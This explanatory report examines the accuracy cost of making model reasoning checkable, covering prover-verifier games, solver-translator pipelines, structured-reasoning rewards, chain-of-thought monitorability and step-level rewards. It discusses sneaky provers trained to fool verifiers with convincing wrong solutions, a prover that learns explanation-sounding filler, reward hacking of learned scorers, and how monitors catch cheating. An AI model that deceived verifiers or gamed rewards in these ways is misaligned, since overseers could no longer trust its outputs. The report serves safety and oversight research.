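Suppose people misjudge 30% of the baseline's solutions and 16% of the helpful prover's, and that each rate is the same for correct and incorrect solutions. These rates are guesses that fit the reported results.

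| Out of 100 solutions | Baseline | Helpful prover |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 80 | 60 |
| Right solutions accepted | 56 | 50 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 6 | 6 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are wrong | 10% | 11% |

The person would get about the same proportion of wrong answers from either model, and slightly more right answers from the illegible one. On these assumptions, better checking only just makes up for the lower accuracy.

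The real rates could differ considerably. The judges saw only problems on which a prover sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so the team left out about a third of the problems in each round because their 128 solutions were all right or all wrong. People may also be much better at rejecting one kind of solution than the other. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of legibility. Users would have a better chance of noticing if a legible model were trying to mislead them, since an unintelligible solution gives them little to examine.

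### The size of the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes, measured by pretraining compute relative to the prover's.

| Verifier's compute | Helpful prover's accuracy | Legibility of its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 of the prover's | Weak, with unstable training | Poor |
| 1/1,000 | Rose over the rounds | Matched the starting model's in human tests |
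| Up to about 1/60 | Followed much the same course as at 1/1,000 | Not reported from human tests |
| Equal to the prover's | Strong | Poor |

With the smallest verifier, the prover became both less accurate and less legible. Its answer to the problem about Shawna's father begins by repeatedly promising to introduce "useful notations" and "useful concepts", then treats the ages as sums of money and concludes that somebody paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak probably can't follow the arithmetic, so the prover learned to produce phrases that only sound like an explanation.

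When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read, much as they were without a verifier. The verifier also did not become harder to fool in later rounds. The team suggests that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model that closely resembles it. The human judgements for this case come from the flawed pilot study. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people can follow a text because a capable model rates it highly.

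Between these extremes, accuracy followed a similar course over a roughly sixteen-fold range of verifier sizes, with no sign that a larger verifier changed how much accuracy the prover lost by being checkable. Larger verifiers were better at resisting deception, however. The team trained separate provers solely to fool each verifier, using all three of the rewards described above. After the first round, none of them fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Two of the three kinds of attack continued to work on the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fourth round.

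Later verifiers were also better at picking a correct solution from a large set that was half right and half wrong. But all these tests cover a limited set of attacks, and the team acknowledges that no simple test could show that a verifier is safe against every prover of the same family.

The failures at the two extremes may partly reflect poor settings. The team tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the training data for the 1/1,000 verifier, then reused that mix for the other sizes. They suspect that very small and very large verifiers also work badly for other reasons, but they did not separate the two explanations.

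### How far the 20 points can be trusted

Some of the loss may have a cause other than legibility. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts, so in half of its training attempts the model was trained to get the answer wrong. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest this may be because it shares weights with the sneaky prover. People judged solutions from the last version of the prover in each round. If the 60% also refers to that version, it was measured after the fall. Training the two provers as separate models would show how much sharing weights reduces accuracy.

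The baseline and the prover also had different amounts of training. The baseline trained for about 8,000 steps, with correct answers as the only goal. In the main prover–verifier run, each round ended as soon as the sneaky prover's wrong solutions became as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. The prover restarted from its initial weights each round, so its final accuracy reflects only the last round of reinforcement learning. The team saw no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and rounds of fixed length, which makes the difference in training less worrying, but they don't report how many points of accuracy it might account for.

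A more basic gap is the lack of a baseline stopped early to preserve its legibility. The baseline passed through 60% accuracy on its way from about 40% to 80%. If its solutions at that point were as easy to check as the helpful prover's, shorter training would have achieved as much as the prover–verifier game. If they were already much harder to check, the game was worth its complexity. The team did have people judge the baseline after 3,000 steps, but a fair test would use the version with the same accuracy as the helpful prover. That test wouldn't change the 20-point difference from the fully trained baseline, but it would show whether the verifier was responsible for the accuracy that remained.

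Limited tuning probably makes the tax look larger than it has to be. The team tuned the mix of data for the verifier but otherwise mostly used ChatGPT's default training settings. Better settings would probably help the prover–verifier game more than the correctness-only baseline, which is simpler and has fewer ways to go wrong.

The choice of problems could bias the result in either direction. The experiment used one dataset of relatively easy problems with fairly standard solutions, and some of the ChatGPT-generated problems may have been labeled with wrong answers. A small verifier can follow grade-school arithmetic but might be unable to check even an excellent explanation of research mathematics, so the tax there could be much larger. In the Ukrainian experiment, too, the constraints removed more of the gain on the harder test. But models that already solve nearly all grade-school problems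 have little accuracy left to lose on them, so the same experiment with a current model might show a smaller tax in percentage points.

The starting model was also unusually well prepared because its fine-tuning data included some of the training problems. The team found similar dynamics when it repeated the game with models without this fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning does not seem to have driven the result.

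Kirchner and colleagues themselves give another reason to think the measured trade-off is too pessimistic. The prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. It had no separate space for rough work, so any detour, abandoned attempt or private shorthand that might have helped it find the answer also risked lowering its score with the verifier. Kim and Lee likewise suggest that the lack of any reasoning before the proof may be a main cause of the tax. The 20 points therefore measure what the prover lost when its working also had to serve as its explanation. A model that could reason first and explain afterwards might lose much less.

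## Can the cost be avoided, or paid in something other than accuracy?

If much of the 20-point accuracy loss in OpenAI's prover–verifier game came from making the prover find an answer and justify it in the same text, separating the two tasks might avoid the loss. One model could solve the problem without having to be readable, and another could rewrite its solution so a reader can check it. Kim and Lee tested this in February 2026 and found almost no loss of accuracy, but they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Other groups have kept accuracy roughly level by using longer reasoning or more computation.

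### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee first train a solver on outcome reward alone, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution step by step. DeepSeek used similar rewriting to prepare R1's training examples, but this translator rewrites every answer the solver gives.

The translator learns by playing a game much like the original one. In its faithful role it must keep the solver's answer, while in its sneaky role it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. As before, a small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and both models restart from their original weights in each of the eight rounds.

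The translator writes four versions of each solution. The verifier scores them, and a program rescales the four scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the faithful role, the rewards are:

- −2 for any version that changes the solver's answer
- −2 for a version that keeps the answer but scores below average
- the rescaled score for an above-average version that keeps a correct answer
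- minus the rescaled score for an above-average version that keeps a wrong answer.

The table applies these rules to four versions with invented scores.

| Version | Rescaled score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, very convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Changes the answer | +0.6 | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps the answer, fairly convincing | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
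| Keeps the answer, unconvincing | −1.7 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is right, the translator does best by keeping the answer and arguing for it as convincingly as possible. When the solver is wrong, correcting the mistake earns −2, so the pair can't learn to be more accurate than the solver. The reward also gives the translator little reason to expose the mistake. With four versions, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7, so the most convincing defence of a wrong answer still earns more than an unconvincing one.

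Here, "faithful" means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's, a much narrower meaning than in research on whether reasoning text reflects a model's computation. A translator that invented a different derivation would still count as faithful if it reached the same answer.

### How much accuracy the translator kept

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, as both solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translator, and tested on another 1,024. For comparison, they also trained a single prover to be both correct and checkable, as in the original game.

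| Model | Accuracy | Share of gain forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% | |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% | 0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% | 0.2% |
| Single prover, correct and checkable | 22.3% | 73% |

The translator's answer matched the solver's on 99.8% of the test problems, and their accuracy differed by about one problem. But this method could hardly have lost much accuracy, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A script that copied that answer beneath meaningless text would have scored 57.0%, the same as the solver. The experiment's value therefore depends on whether the translations are easier to check.

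The evidence on that is thin. The sneaky translator needed more training steps in the second round to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. The faithful translator's text generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. Kim and Lee ran no human tests. The solver got 43% of the test wrong, and they do not report how often the final verifier rejected translations of those wrong answers. With an even smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, they saw little improvement in legibility.

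One of their samples shows how a shorter translation can be harder to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Before its checkability training, the translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and gave the correct answer, 168. After eight rounds, it wrote down 42 and 126, then gave 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's final version shows the same working but gives 126. The two solutions differ only in their last line, so a reader has to do the missing addition to know which is right. A verifier that can add two numbers doesn't need the sum written out, so training on its scores may remove steps that another reader would want.

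#### Why the single prover did so badly

The single prover lost 34.7 points, compared with 20 for OpenAI's. The loss was about three-quarters of the gain from correctness training, compared with half for OpenAI's. Kim and Lee propose letting the prover reason before it writes its proof, which might avoid much of the loss without a translator, but they did not test this.

Kim and Lee also used much smaller models than OpenAI did, with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, different prompts and a different training objective for the verifier. Unlike OpenAI, they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, because training was otherwise too slow. They stopped the single prover's training in the fourth round, when its sneaky version could no longer match the helpful version's verifier scores. As in OpenAI's experiment, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through a round.

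The single prover also started each round from a model that solved 9.6% of the problems, while the translator worked from the output of a solver that had already trained for up to eight passes through the data. Starting the prover from the trained solver's weights would better show how much accuracy is lost by requiring checkable text.

### Checking an answer without seeing how the model found it

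The main objection to a translator is that it makes the solution readable but leaves the solver's reasoning unchanged. A reader can check whether the rewritten argument supports the answer but can't tell how the solver reached that answer. If the solver guessed, recalled the answer from its training data or exploited a flaw in the scoring program, the translator could still write a plausible derivation. The method also doesn't supervise the solver's own steps, which may still be unreadable, and judging the translated steps instead would train the translator rather than the solver.

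The reply is that for many purposes the origin of an argument doesn't matter. A valid proof establishes its conclusion even if its author first guessed the result. The solver's original reasoning may not be a reliable record of how it found the answer anyway, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues for models trained on outcomes. Someone who insists on reading that reasoning could accept a large loss of accuracy and still not learn where the answer came from.

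This reply works best where a reader can check an answer from the argument alone. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that, in mathematics and logic, chains of thought that help weaker models finish a problem are also easier for weak monitors to verify. The relationship was weaker for reasoning that depends on facts. A translated argument about chemistry or history can be easy to follow yet rest on a false premise that the reader cannot check.

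The reply is even weaker when the concern is how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that, in almost every setting it examined, monitors that read the chain of thought detected misbehaviour and other properties much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. A translation can help a user decide whether to trust an answer, but it is a final output, so it can't replace a readable chain of thought for someone looking for signs of cheating.

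Keeping the two jobs in separate models may also help with monitoring. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists as a risk to monitoring that one model usually writes both the reasoning and the rewarded output. Training that model to produce more convincing outputs can also change how it reasons, even if nobody grades the reasoning. In Kim and Lee's design, the pressure to be convincing changes only the translator. The solver is still subject to outcome reward, though, so its text can drift for the usual reasons.

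### Training one model to organise its reasoning

A developer can instead train a single model to write clearly, which constrains it less than a sceptical verifier would. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to divide their reasoning into labelled sections. The model restates the problem, lists the facts and writes a plan. It then works through the solution, referring back to those sections, gives an answer, and rates its confidence from 0 to 10.

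The baseline is well matched to the structured version. Both versions of each model learned from worked examples based on a set of 10,000 mathematics problems. They then trained by reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems, including 1,400 from the same set that Qwen3-8B had failed to solve. The baseline was rewarded only for correct answers. The structured version's reward gave equal weight to correctness, the right sections in the right order, references to earlier sections, and accurate confidence.

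Accuracy was almost the same with and without structure on grade-school problems and MATH-500, and slightly higher with structure on GPQA Diamond. The largest gap on the main tests was on AIME 2024. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also generally wrote shorter reasoning when it was structured, so they did not keep their accuracy by writing more.

On harder competitions, the structured models did worse in all nine comparisons. The table gives the baseline's accuracy first, then the structured model's. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

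| Model size | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 30.0% → 29.0% | 22.0% → 15.7% | 18.3% → 15.7% |
| 4B | 57.0% → 47.7% | 33.0% → 29.0% | 34.3% → 28.0% |
| 8B | 68.3% → 56.7% | 40.0% → 34.3% | 41.7% → 38.0% |

The average loss is 5.6 points. The nine results come from only three pairs of trained models, so they are not independent. Accuracy also varies between training runs. When Sun and colleagues trained the smallest structured model three times with identical settings, its accuracy on grade-school problems ranged from 74.5% to 83.0%. Still, the losses were larger on average for the two bigger models, and they are consistent with the Ukrainian experiment, where a readability constraint also removed more of the gain on harder problems.

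Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to the reward, which directs part of the training effort toward goals other than correctness. Under its weights, a wrong answer with perfect structure, every reference and a confidence of 0 scores 0.75, while a right answer with a confidence of 10 but a missing section and no references scores 0.5. Such cases were rare by the end of training, when the models followed the format more than 99.7% of the time, but earlier updates could have favoured well-formatted wrong answers over poorly formatted right ones.

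The benefit to human readers was also small. In 240 comparisons of the 8-billion-parameter models, people preferred the structured reasoning 52.4% of the time and the baseline's 46.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Strong preferences were more often for structure (26.4% against 10.1%). An automated judge, QwQ-32B, chose the structured reasoning much more often than people did, including in 68% of comparisons for the 8-billion-parameter model on the harder competitions. Relying on that judge alone would have overstated the benefit gained in return for the lost accuracy.

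Two other projects report gains. *TRACE* (2026) adds a reward for argument structure, based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. After training on grade-school problems, a model with this reward reached 84.69% accuracy, while one rewarded only for accuracy and length reached 77.86%. The length reward encouraged longer reasoning, so the comparison doesn't include a model trained for correctness alone. The structure reward may also have helped by giving the model feedback when its attempts are all right or all wrong, since it learns nothing from an accuracy reward alone in those cases.

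*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a planner whose reasoning goes to a separate, frozen model that writes the final code or solution. The planner's reward is a score for the quality of its reasoning multiplied by how much that reasoning improves the other model's results, so polished but useless reasoning gets no reward. On code and mathematics, the two-model system did better than one trained only on the final results. Because the planner's task includes helping the other model succeed, clear reasoning conflicts less with correct answers than it does when a model reasons only for itself.

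### Paying in longer reasoning

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-OSS-120B to make its chain of thought more informative. The reward was higher when the model's final output was easier to predict from the chain that preceded it than from other chains for the same question. A separate constraint limited how much training could change the output that follows a given chain.

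The team used Emmons and colleagues' grading prompts to score legibility and coverage from 0 to 4, then took the geometric mean of the two scores. The table shows the results before and after training under the looser of two limits.

| Test | Median length in tokens | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 881 → 1,269 (+44%) | 50.4% → 49.6% | 3.79 → 3.84 |
| MMLU-Pro | 258 → 347 (+34%) | 78.6% → 79.0% | 3.96 → 3.97 |
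| AIME 2024–2025 | 2,646 → 3,331 (+26%) | 77.9% → 80.8% | 3.87 → 3.88 |

Accuracy did not clearly change on GPQA Diamond or AIME. The 2.9-point rise on AIME is only about 7 answers out of 240. The chains did become longer, by a quarter to almost a half. Their scores improved little because the original chains already scored close to the maximum. On AIME, the average score for the worst of four chains per question fell slightly, from 3.77 to 3.75. The tighter limit added only 5–9% to the length and produced even smaller changes in the combined score.

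The method helped more when a model's reasoning had become too terse. Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a penalty for long responses. On GPQA Diamond, the median chain shrank from 881 tokens to 261, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48, and accuracy fell from 50.4% to 44.3%. Further training with the method then raised the score to 3.66 and accuracy to 46.6%, and the median chain grew to 384 tokens. This recovered 56% of the lost score and reversed only a fifth of the reduction in length.

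On AIME, the same compression cut accuracy from 77.9% to 58.8%, and the further training raised it to 64.2%. Readability and accuracy fell and recovered together because both depended on the model writing out enough steps. Anyone who started with a model trained to be brief might find that making its reasoning more readable raised accuracy, although much of the gain could come simply from longer reasoning.

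### Paying in computation

OpenAI's study of monitorability describes a larger trade. It uses 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments between them, of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with few possible routes to a solution, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask whether the monitor can identify the route taken.
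- Outcome-property tests ask whether the monitor can predict a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Across two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning at its current scale does not materially reduce monitorability, but notes that it has data from only two runs and that much larger runs could behave differently. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that they might, because outcome-based training lacks the human-written or human-graded data that kept earlier models' text readable. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, so OpenAI's 2025 result is a poor guide to the newest models. The later report does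 not show that more reinforcement learning caused the decline.

These findings are consistent with the evidence that outcome training can make reasoning hard to read, because a monitor can often predict cheating from a few revealing phrases in a chain that a person would struggle to follow in full.

#### A smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI also pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models with similar average scores on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and Codeforces.

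A smaller model at higher effort could often replace a large model at low effort with comparable capability. The smaller model was also easier to monitor, probably because it does less computation for each token and so has to write down more of the reasoning that a larger model can do without writing it out.

Matching a large model's capability with a smaller model that reasons for longer takes more computation when the model answers. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax", and also uses the term for the small loss of capability when computation is held equal. With a fixed amount of extra computation, a developer would get slightly higher accuracy by letting the large model reason for longer, but much better monitorability by using the smaller model.

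In its account of the study, OpenAI marks compute multipliers on a chart but gives no overall figure for the extra computation. The computation needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. For example, a model a tenth of the size that writes 20 times as many tokens would use about twice as much computation, which is a tax of 100% by Leike's measure. Users might also wait longer for an answer, which OpenAI did not consider.

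This trade is available only below the top of the capability range, because no smaller model can match the largest one running at full effort. On the hardest problems, developers must still choose between capability and monitorability. The measurements are also limited, since OpenAI trained each model once and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade could look different on unfamiliar tasks.

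Developers can also limit the extra computation to answers that need a closer look. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint, while the original reasoning was still in the context. This generally improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time, and repeating the question improved it further. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, and monitors that saw only the model's reply to the question improved less.

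## What happens to accuracy when the reasoning steps themselves are rewarded?

Rewarding good reasoning steps as well as correct answers has mostly raised accuracy in small models. In two experiments from 2026, most of the gains over training on answers alone were between 4 and 7 percentage points, although one mixture of the two rewards lowered accuracy by 4 points. Neither experiment required the steps to be readable, so the gains don't show that reasoning can be kept readable without losing accuracy. DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and abandoned them.

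### Three ways to score a step

Whether a step reward favours readable text depends on how each step gets its score. In one of the SPAR group's garbled solutions, a model subtracted 240 from 800 in the middle of code fragments and words from several scripts. A developer could score that line in three ways:

- A person reads the line and labels it correct or incorrect. The line has to be readable enough for the person to find and follow the subtraction.
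- The model continues from that line many times, and a program records how often it reaches the right answer. If 7 of 8 continuations do, the line scores 0.875. Nobody has to read it, so the gibberish doesn't lower its score.
- A judge, either a person or a model, scores how clear and sensible the line is. This demands readability directly, and the line would score badly even though its arithmetic is right.

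People can't label every step of every attempt during training, and sampling continuations from each step takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore usually train a separate model, called a process reward model or step scorer, on a limited set of labels and use its predictions as the reward.

How readable a step must be to pass human labeling depends on the labelers' instructions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to find the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the model would have to undo to reach the answer, so a clumsy but correct step would pass. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) were stricter in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, where an acceptable step had to be reasonable, correct, and limited to computations that a reader could easily verify. Their labels therefore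 partly reward checkability, since a correct leap that nobody could easily check would fail.

None of the experiments below rewards steps for being clear. The closest comparison is Sun and colleagues' reward for labelled sections and cross-references, which lowered accuracy by an average of 5.6 points on the harder competitions. The prover–verifier reward scores whole solutions, and the language-consistency reward counts words across the whole chain, so neither applies to individual steps.

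### Early results on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. They used a simple form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration, in which the model writes many candidate solutions, a rule selects the good ones, and the model learns to imitate them before the cycle repeats. The team compared three selection rules:

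- Final answer: keep solutions that reach the right answer.
- Predicted success: keep the solution with the highest score from a model that has learned to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer.
- Human step labels: build the solution one step at a time, each time choosing from 96 candidates the step with the highest score from a model trained on people's labels.

Some runs started from the original model with five worked examples in its prompt, and others from the model after it had been trained to imitate human-written solutions. In the table, "flawed reasoning" is the share of right answers with at least one step that human annotators judged wrong. The last two columns are for answers that a scorer helped select from 96 attempts.

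| Starting point | Selection rule in training | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, selected | Flawed reasoning, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Final answer | 36.4% | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted model | Predicted success | 31.5% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | No further training | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions | Final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human solutions | Predicted success | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
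| Human solutions | Human step labels | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Among the models that had imitated human solutions, basing the reward on human step labels instead of final answers reduced the share of wrong answers by 0.6 percentage points on single attempts and by 1.3 points when one answer was selected from several attempts. With 1,319 test problems, differences this small could be chance, so the step reward showed no visible loss of accuracy and no clear gain.

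This work is best known for finding that process and outcome training lead to similar accuracy. That finding comes from a different comparison, in which "process" training means imitating human solutions, with no step reward. By majority vote, the model trained this way got 22.3% of answers wrong, and one trained on final answers without human solutions got 23.5% wrong. The models differed more in their reasoning, which was flawed in 11.4% and 19.8% of their correct answers, respectively. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the outcome-trained model correctly answers that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its working includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

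The starting point seems to have affected the reasoning more than the reward did. Training on final answers produced a flawed-reasoning rate of 12.4% when it began from the prompted model and 3.7% when it began from human solutions. Uesato and colleagues give 12.4% as the best result for any model trained directly on final answers, but their own results include the 3.7%. All these rates are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find an error, and 22.8% if one were enough.

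Rewarding predicted success also produced sound reasoning, even though nobody had labelled any steps for it. The scorer behind this reward matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, probably because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields, a scorer trained on outcomes might give high scores to bad steps that happen to work.

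The team ran five rounds of each kind of training and used test errors to choose the best one, so the results don't show whether the small differences grew or shrank as training continued.

### The claim of a negative alignment tax

Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. But they tested this without reinforcement learning. A fixed model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The team varied only the scorer, which chose one solution from a sample of them, and checked that solution's final answer.

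The team trained the step scorer on about 800,000 human labels for steps from 75,000 solutions. The scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with four steps at 0.95 scores about 0.81. If one of those steps gets 0.3 instead, the score falls to 0.26, so a single doubtful step can rule out an otherwise convincing solution.

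This scorer chose correct solutions to 78.2% of the problems. The team also tested it on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where it chose from 100 solutions to each. The step scorer reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

These two scorers had learned from different sets of solutions, so the team ran a smaller experiment with identical sets. The large step scorer replaced the human labellers, marking each solution either step by step or as a whole. Small scorers trained on the step labels still picked correct solutions more often than those trained on whole-solution labels or final answers. Lightman and colleagues think this is because a step label shows where a solution goes wrong, while a scorer trained on outcomes has to infer it. They attribute the smaller differences in Uesato and colleagues' work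 to its much smaller set of step labels, about 10,000.

This is good evidence that step labels produce better judges of solutions, but much weaker evidence about a model trained on those judges' scores. A single model, already fine-tuned to write in separate steps, wrote all the solutions, and choosing among them couldn't make its writing more or less readable. The experiment therefore can't measure how much accuracy a model loses by keeping its reasoning readable. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each update makes the model more likely to write text that the scorer rates highly, including text that the scorer overrates.

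### DeepSeek's case against learned step rewards

DeepSeek says it avoids learned rewards on reasoning tasks mainly because of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a learned scorer's mistakes. It had found that this may happen during large-scale training, so neither of R1-Zero's two rewards used a learned scorer. Retraining the scorer to correct its mistakes takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

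The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists step scorers among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether an intermediate step was correct. Labels from a model may be too inaccurate, and human labelling is difficult to scale. DeepSeek adds that taking the reward from a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

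DeepSeek had related trouble with a value model, which guides a search by estimating how promising a partial solution is. The value model could help a finished language model find better answers, but DeepSeek struggled to keep improving the language model through repeated rounds of search and training.

DeepSeek found step scorers useful for ranking finished solutions, which agrees with Lightman and colleagues' result. But in reinforcement learning, it judged their advantages limited compared with the extra computation. It gives no accuracy figures for these attempts, so they could have lowered accuracy or raised it too little to be worthwhile. DeepSeek also says its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

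### Comparing step and outcome rewards directly

Checking reasoning steps against a worked solution avoids the need for a learned scorer. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) did this in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on grade-school problems that come with step-by-step solutions. Each run used the same settings, with 580 training steps and five attempts per problem, and the runs differed only in the reward.

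The step reward is the proportion of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The team combined it with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

R = λ × (step reward) + (1 − λ) × (outcome reward)

The table shows accuracy for five values of λ. For three of the five models, it also shows how many of 45 test questions had a logically valid chain of reasoning, calculated from the proportions the team reports.

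| λ (weight on steps) | Accuracy | Valid chains out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 49.30% | – |
| 0.5 | 57.40% | – |
| 0.9 | 61.10% | 27 |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.73% | 10 |

Adding a step reward raised accuracy by 3.7 points when the two rewards had equal weight and by 7.4 points when the step reward had nine-tenths of the weight. A small step reward lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, which the team attributes to conflict between the two rewards. Some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. When Sun and colleagues repeated one of their own runs, accuracy on grade-school problems varied by up to 8.5 points.

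The most accurate model had the fewest valid chains. Compared with the outcome-only model, the model trained on steps alone had fewer valid chains, its chains differed more from the reference length (by 6.5 steps on average instead of 3.6), and a smaller share of its steps matched the reference (64% against 77%). It tended to write long chains that repeated or contradicted themselves. These results contradict Palandye and colleagues' summary, which states that training on steps alone made steps more valid and brought chains closer to the reference length. The model trained with nine-tenths of the reward weight on steps did best on all three measures, though the sample was only 45 questions.

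A reward for matching numbers requires the model to follow the reference solution, but it doesn't require clear prose around the numbers. At λ = 0.9, a model that reaches the right answer by a valid route of its own, with only one of its four steps matching, scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325. A wrong answer with three of four steps matching scores 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so training would favour the wrong answer.

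The step reward also gives the model information from human-written solutions, which the outcome reward does not. A fairer baseline would first imitate those solutions and then train on outcomes, as some of Uesato and colleagues' models did. Step rewards might have a smaller advantage over that baseline.

#### Keeping the outcome in charge

A learned scorer can work without reference solutions, but it may give high scores to fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes PROGRS, a method for limiting this problem. At each step, the scorer estimates how likely the solution is to succeed. PROGRS combines these estimates into a score for the whole solution, which it lowers when the estimates fluctuate sharply between neighbouring steps.

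PROGRS then adjusts the scores of wrong solutions. Among all the attempts at one problem, it subtracts the average score of the wrong attempts from each wrong attempt, and leaves the scores of correct ones unchanged. The final advantage is

A = A_outcome + λ × (adjusted step score)

where A_outcome is the usual advantage from the final answer and λ again sets the strength of the step reward.

In one example, the model has to maximise (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumes that all four numbers are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The argument is orderly and scores 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of wrong attempts at this problem, leaves an adjusted score of only 0.093. The model still gets a little credit for the best of its wrong attempts, but the adjusted scores of all the wrong attempts average zero.

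Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average update. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every attempt. But they subtract it only from wrong attempts, so it also removes a push towards wrong answers. Removing that push is the purpose of the method, and it better explains why the subtraction should help.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on hard competition problems, with and without the step score. The step scores came from a separate 7-billion-parameter model that did not change during training. Trained with 8 attempts per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for an outcome-only model trained with 16. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the scores were 59.0% and 52.0%. Trained with 4 attempts, PROGRS scored 23.6% on MinervaMath, a harder set, compared with 18.8%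 for the outcome-only model trained with 16. Scores on AIME were low and variable, and the team treats its small lead there as only suggestive.

The unequal number of attempts should favour the outcome-only model, which makes PROGRS's lead more impressive. But PROGRS also used the judgements of a model more than four times the size of the one being trained. Some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge, and running that model adds to the compute needed for training. Since the scorer predicts success, it can reward steps that a person can't follow.

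#### Will the advantage last?

Both experiments compared trained models at a single point in training, so they don't show whether step rewards raise the accuracy a model can eventually reach or whether an outcome-only model would catch up with more training.

The gap should narrow as the model improves. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of five attempts will all fail about 59% of the time, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from outcome reward alone. A step reward can still distinguish between those failures. Once the model solves the problem half the time, only about 6% of groups are all right or all wrong, so the extra information matters less, though harder problems would restore the advantage of step rewards.

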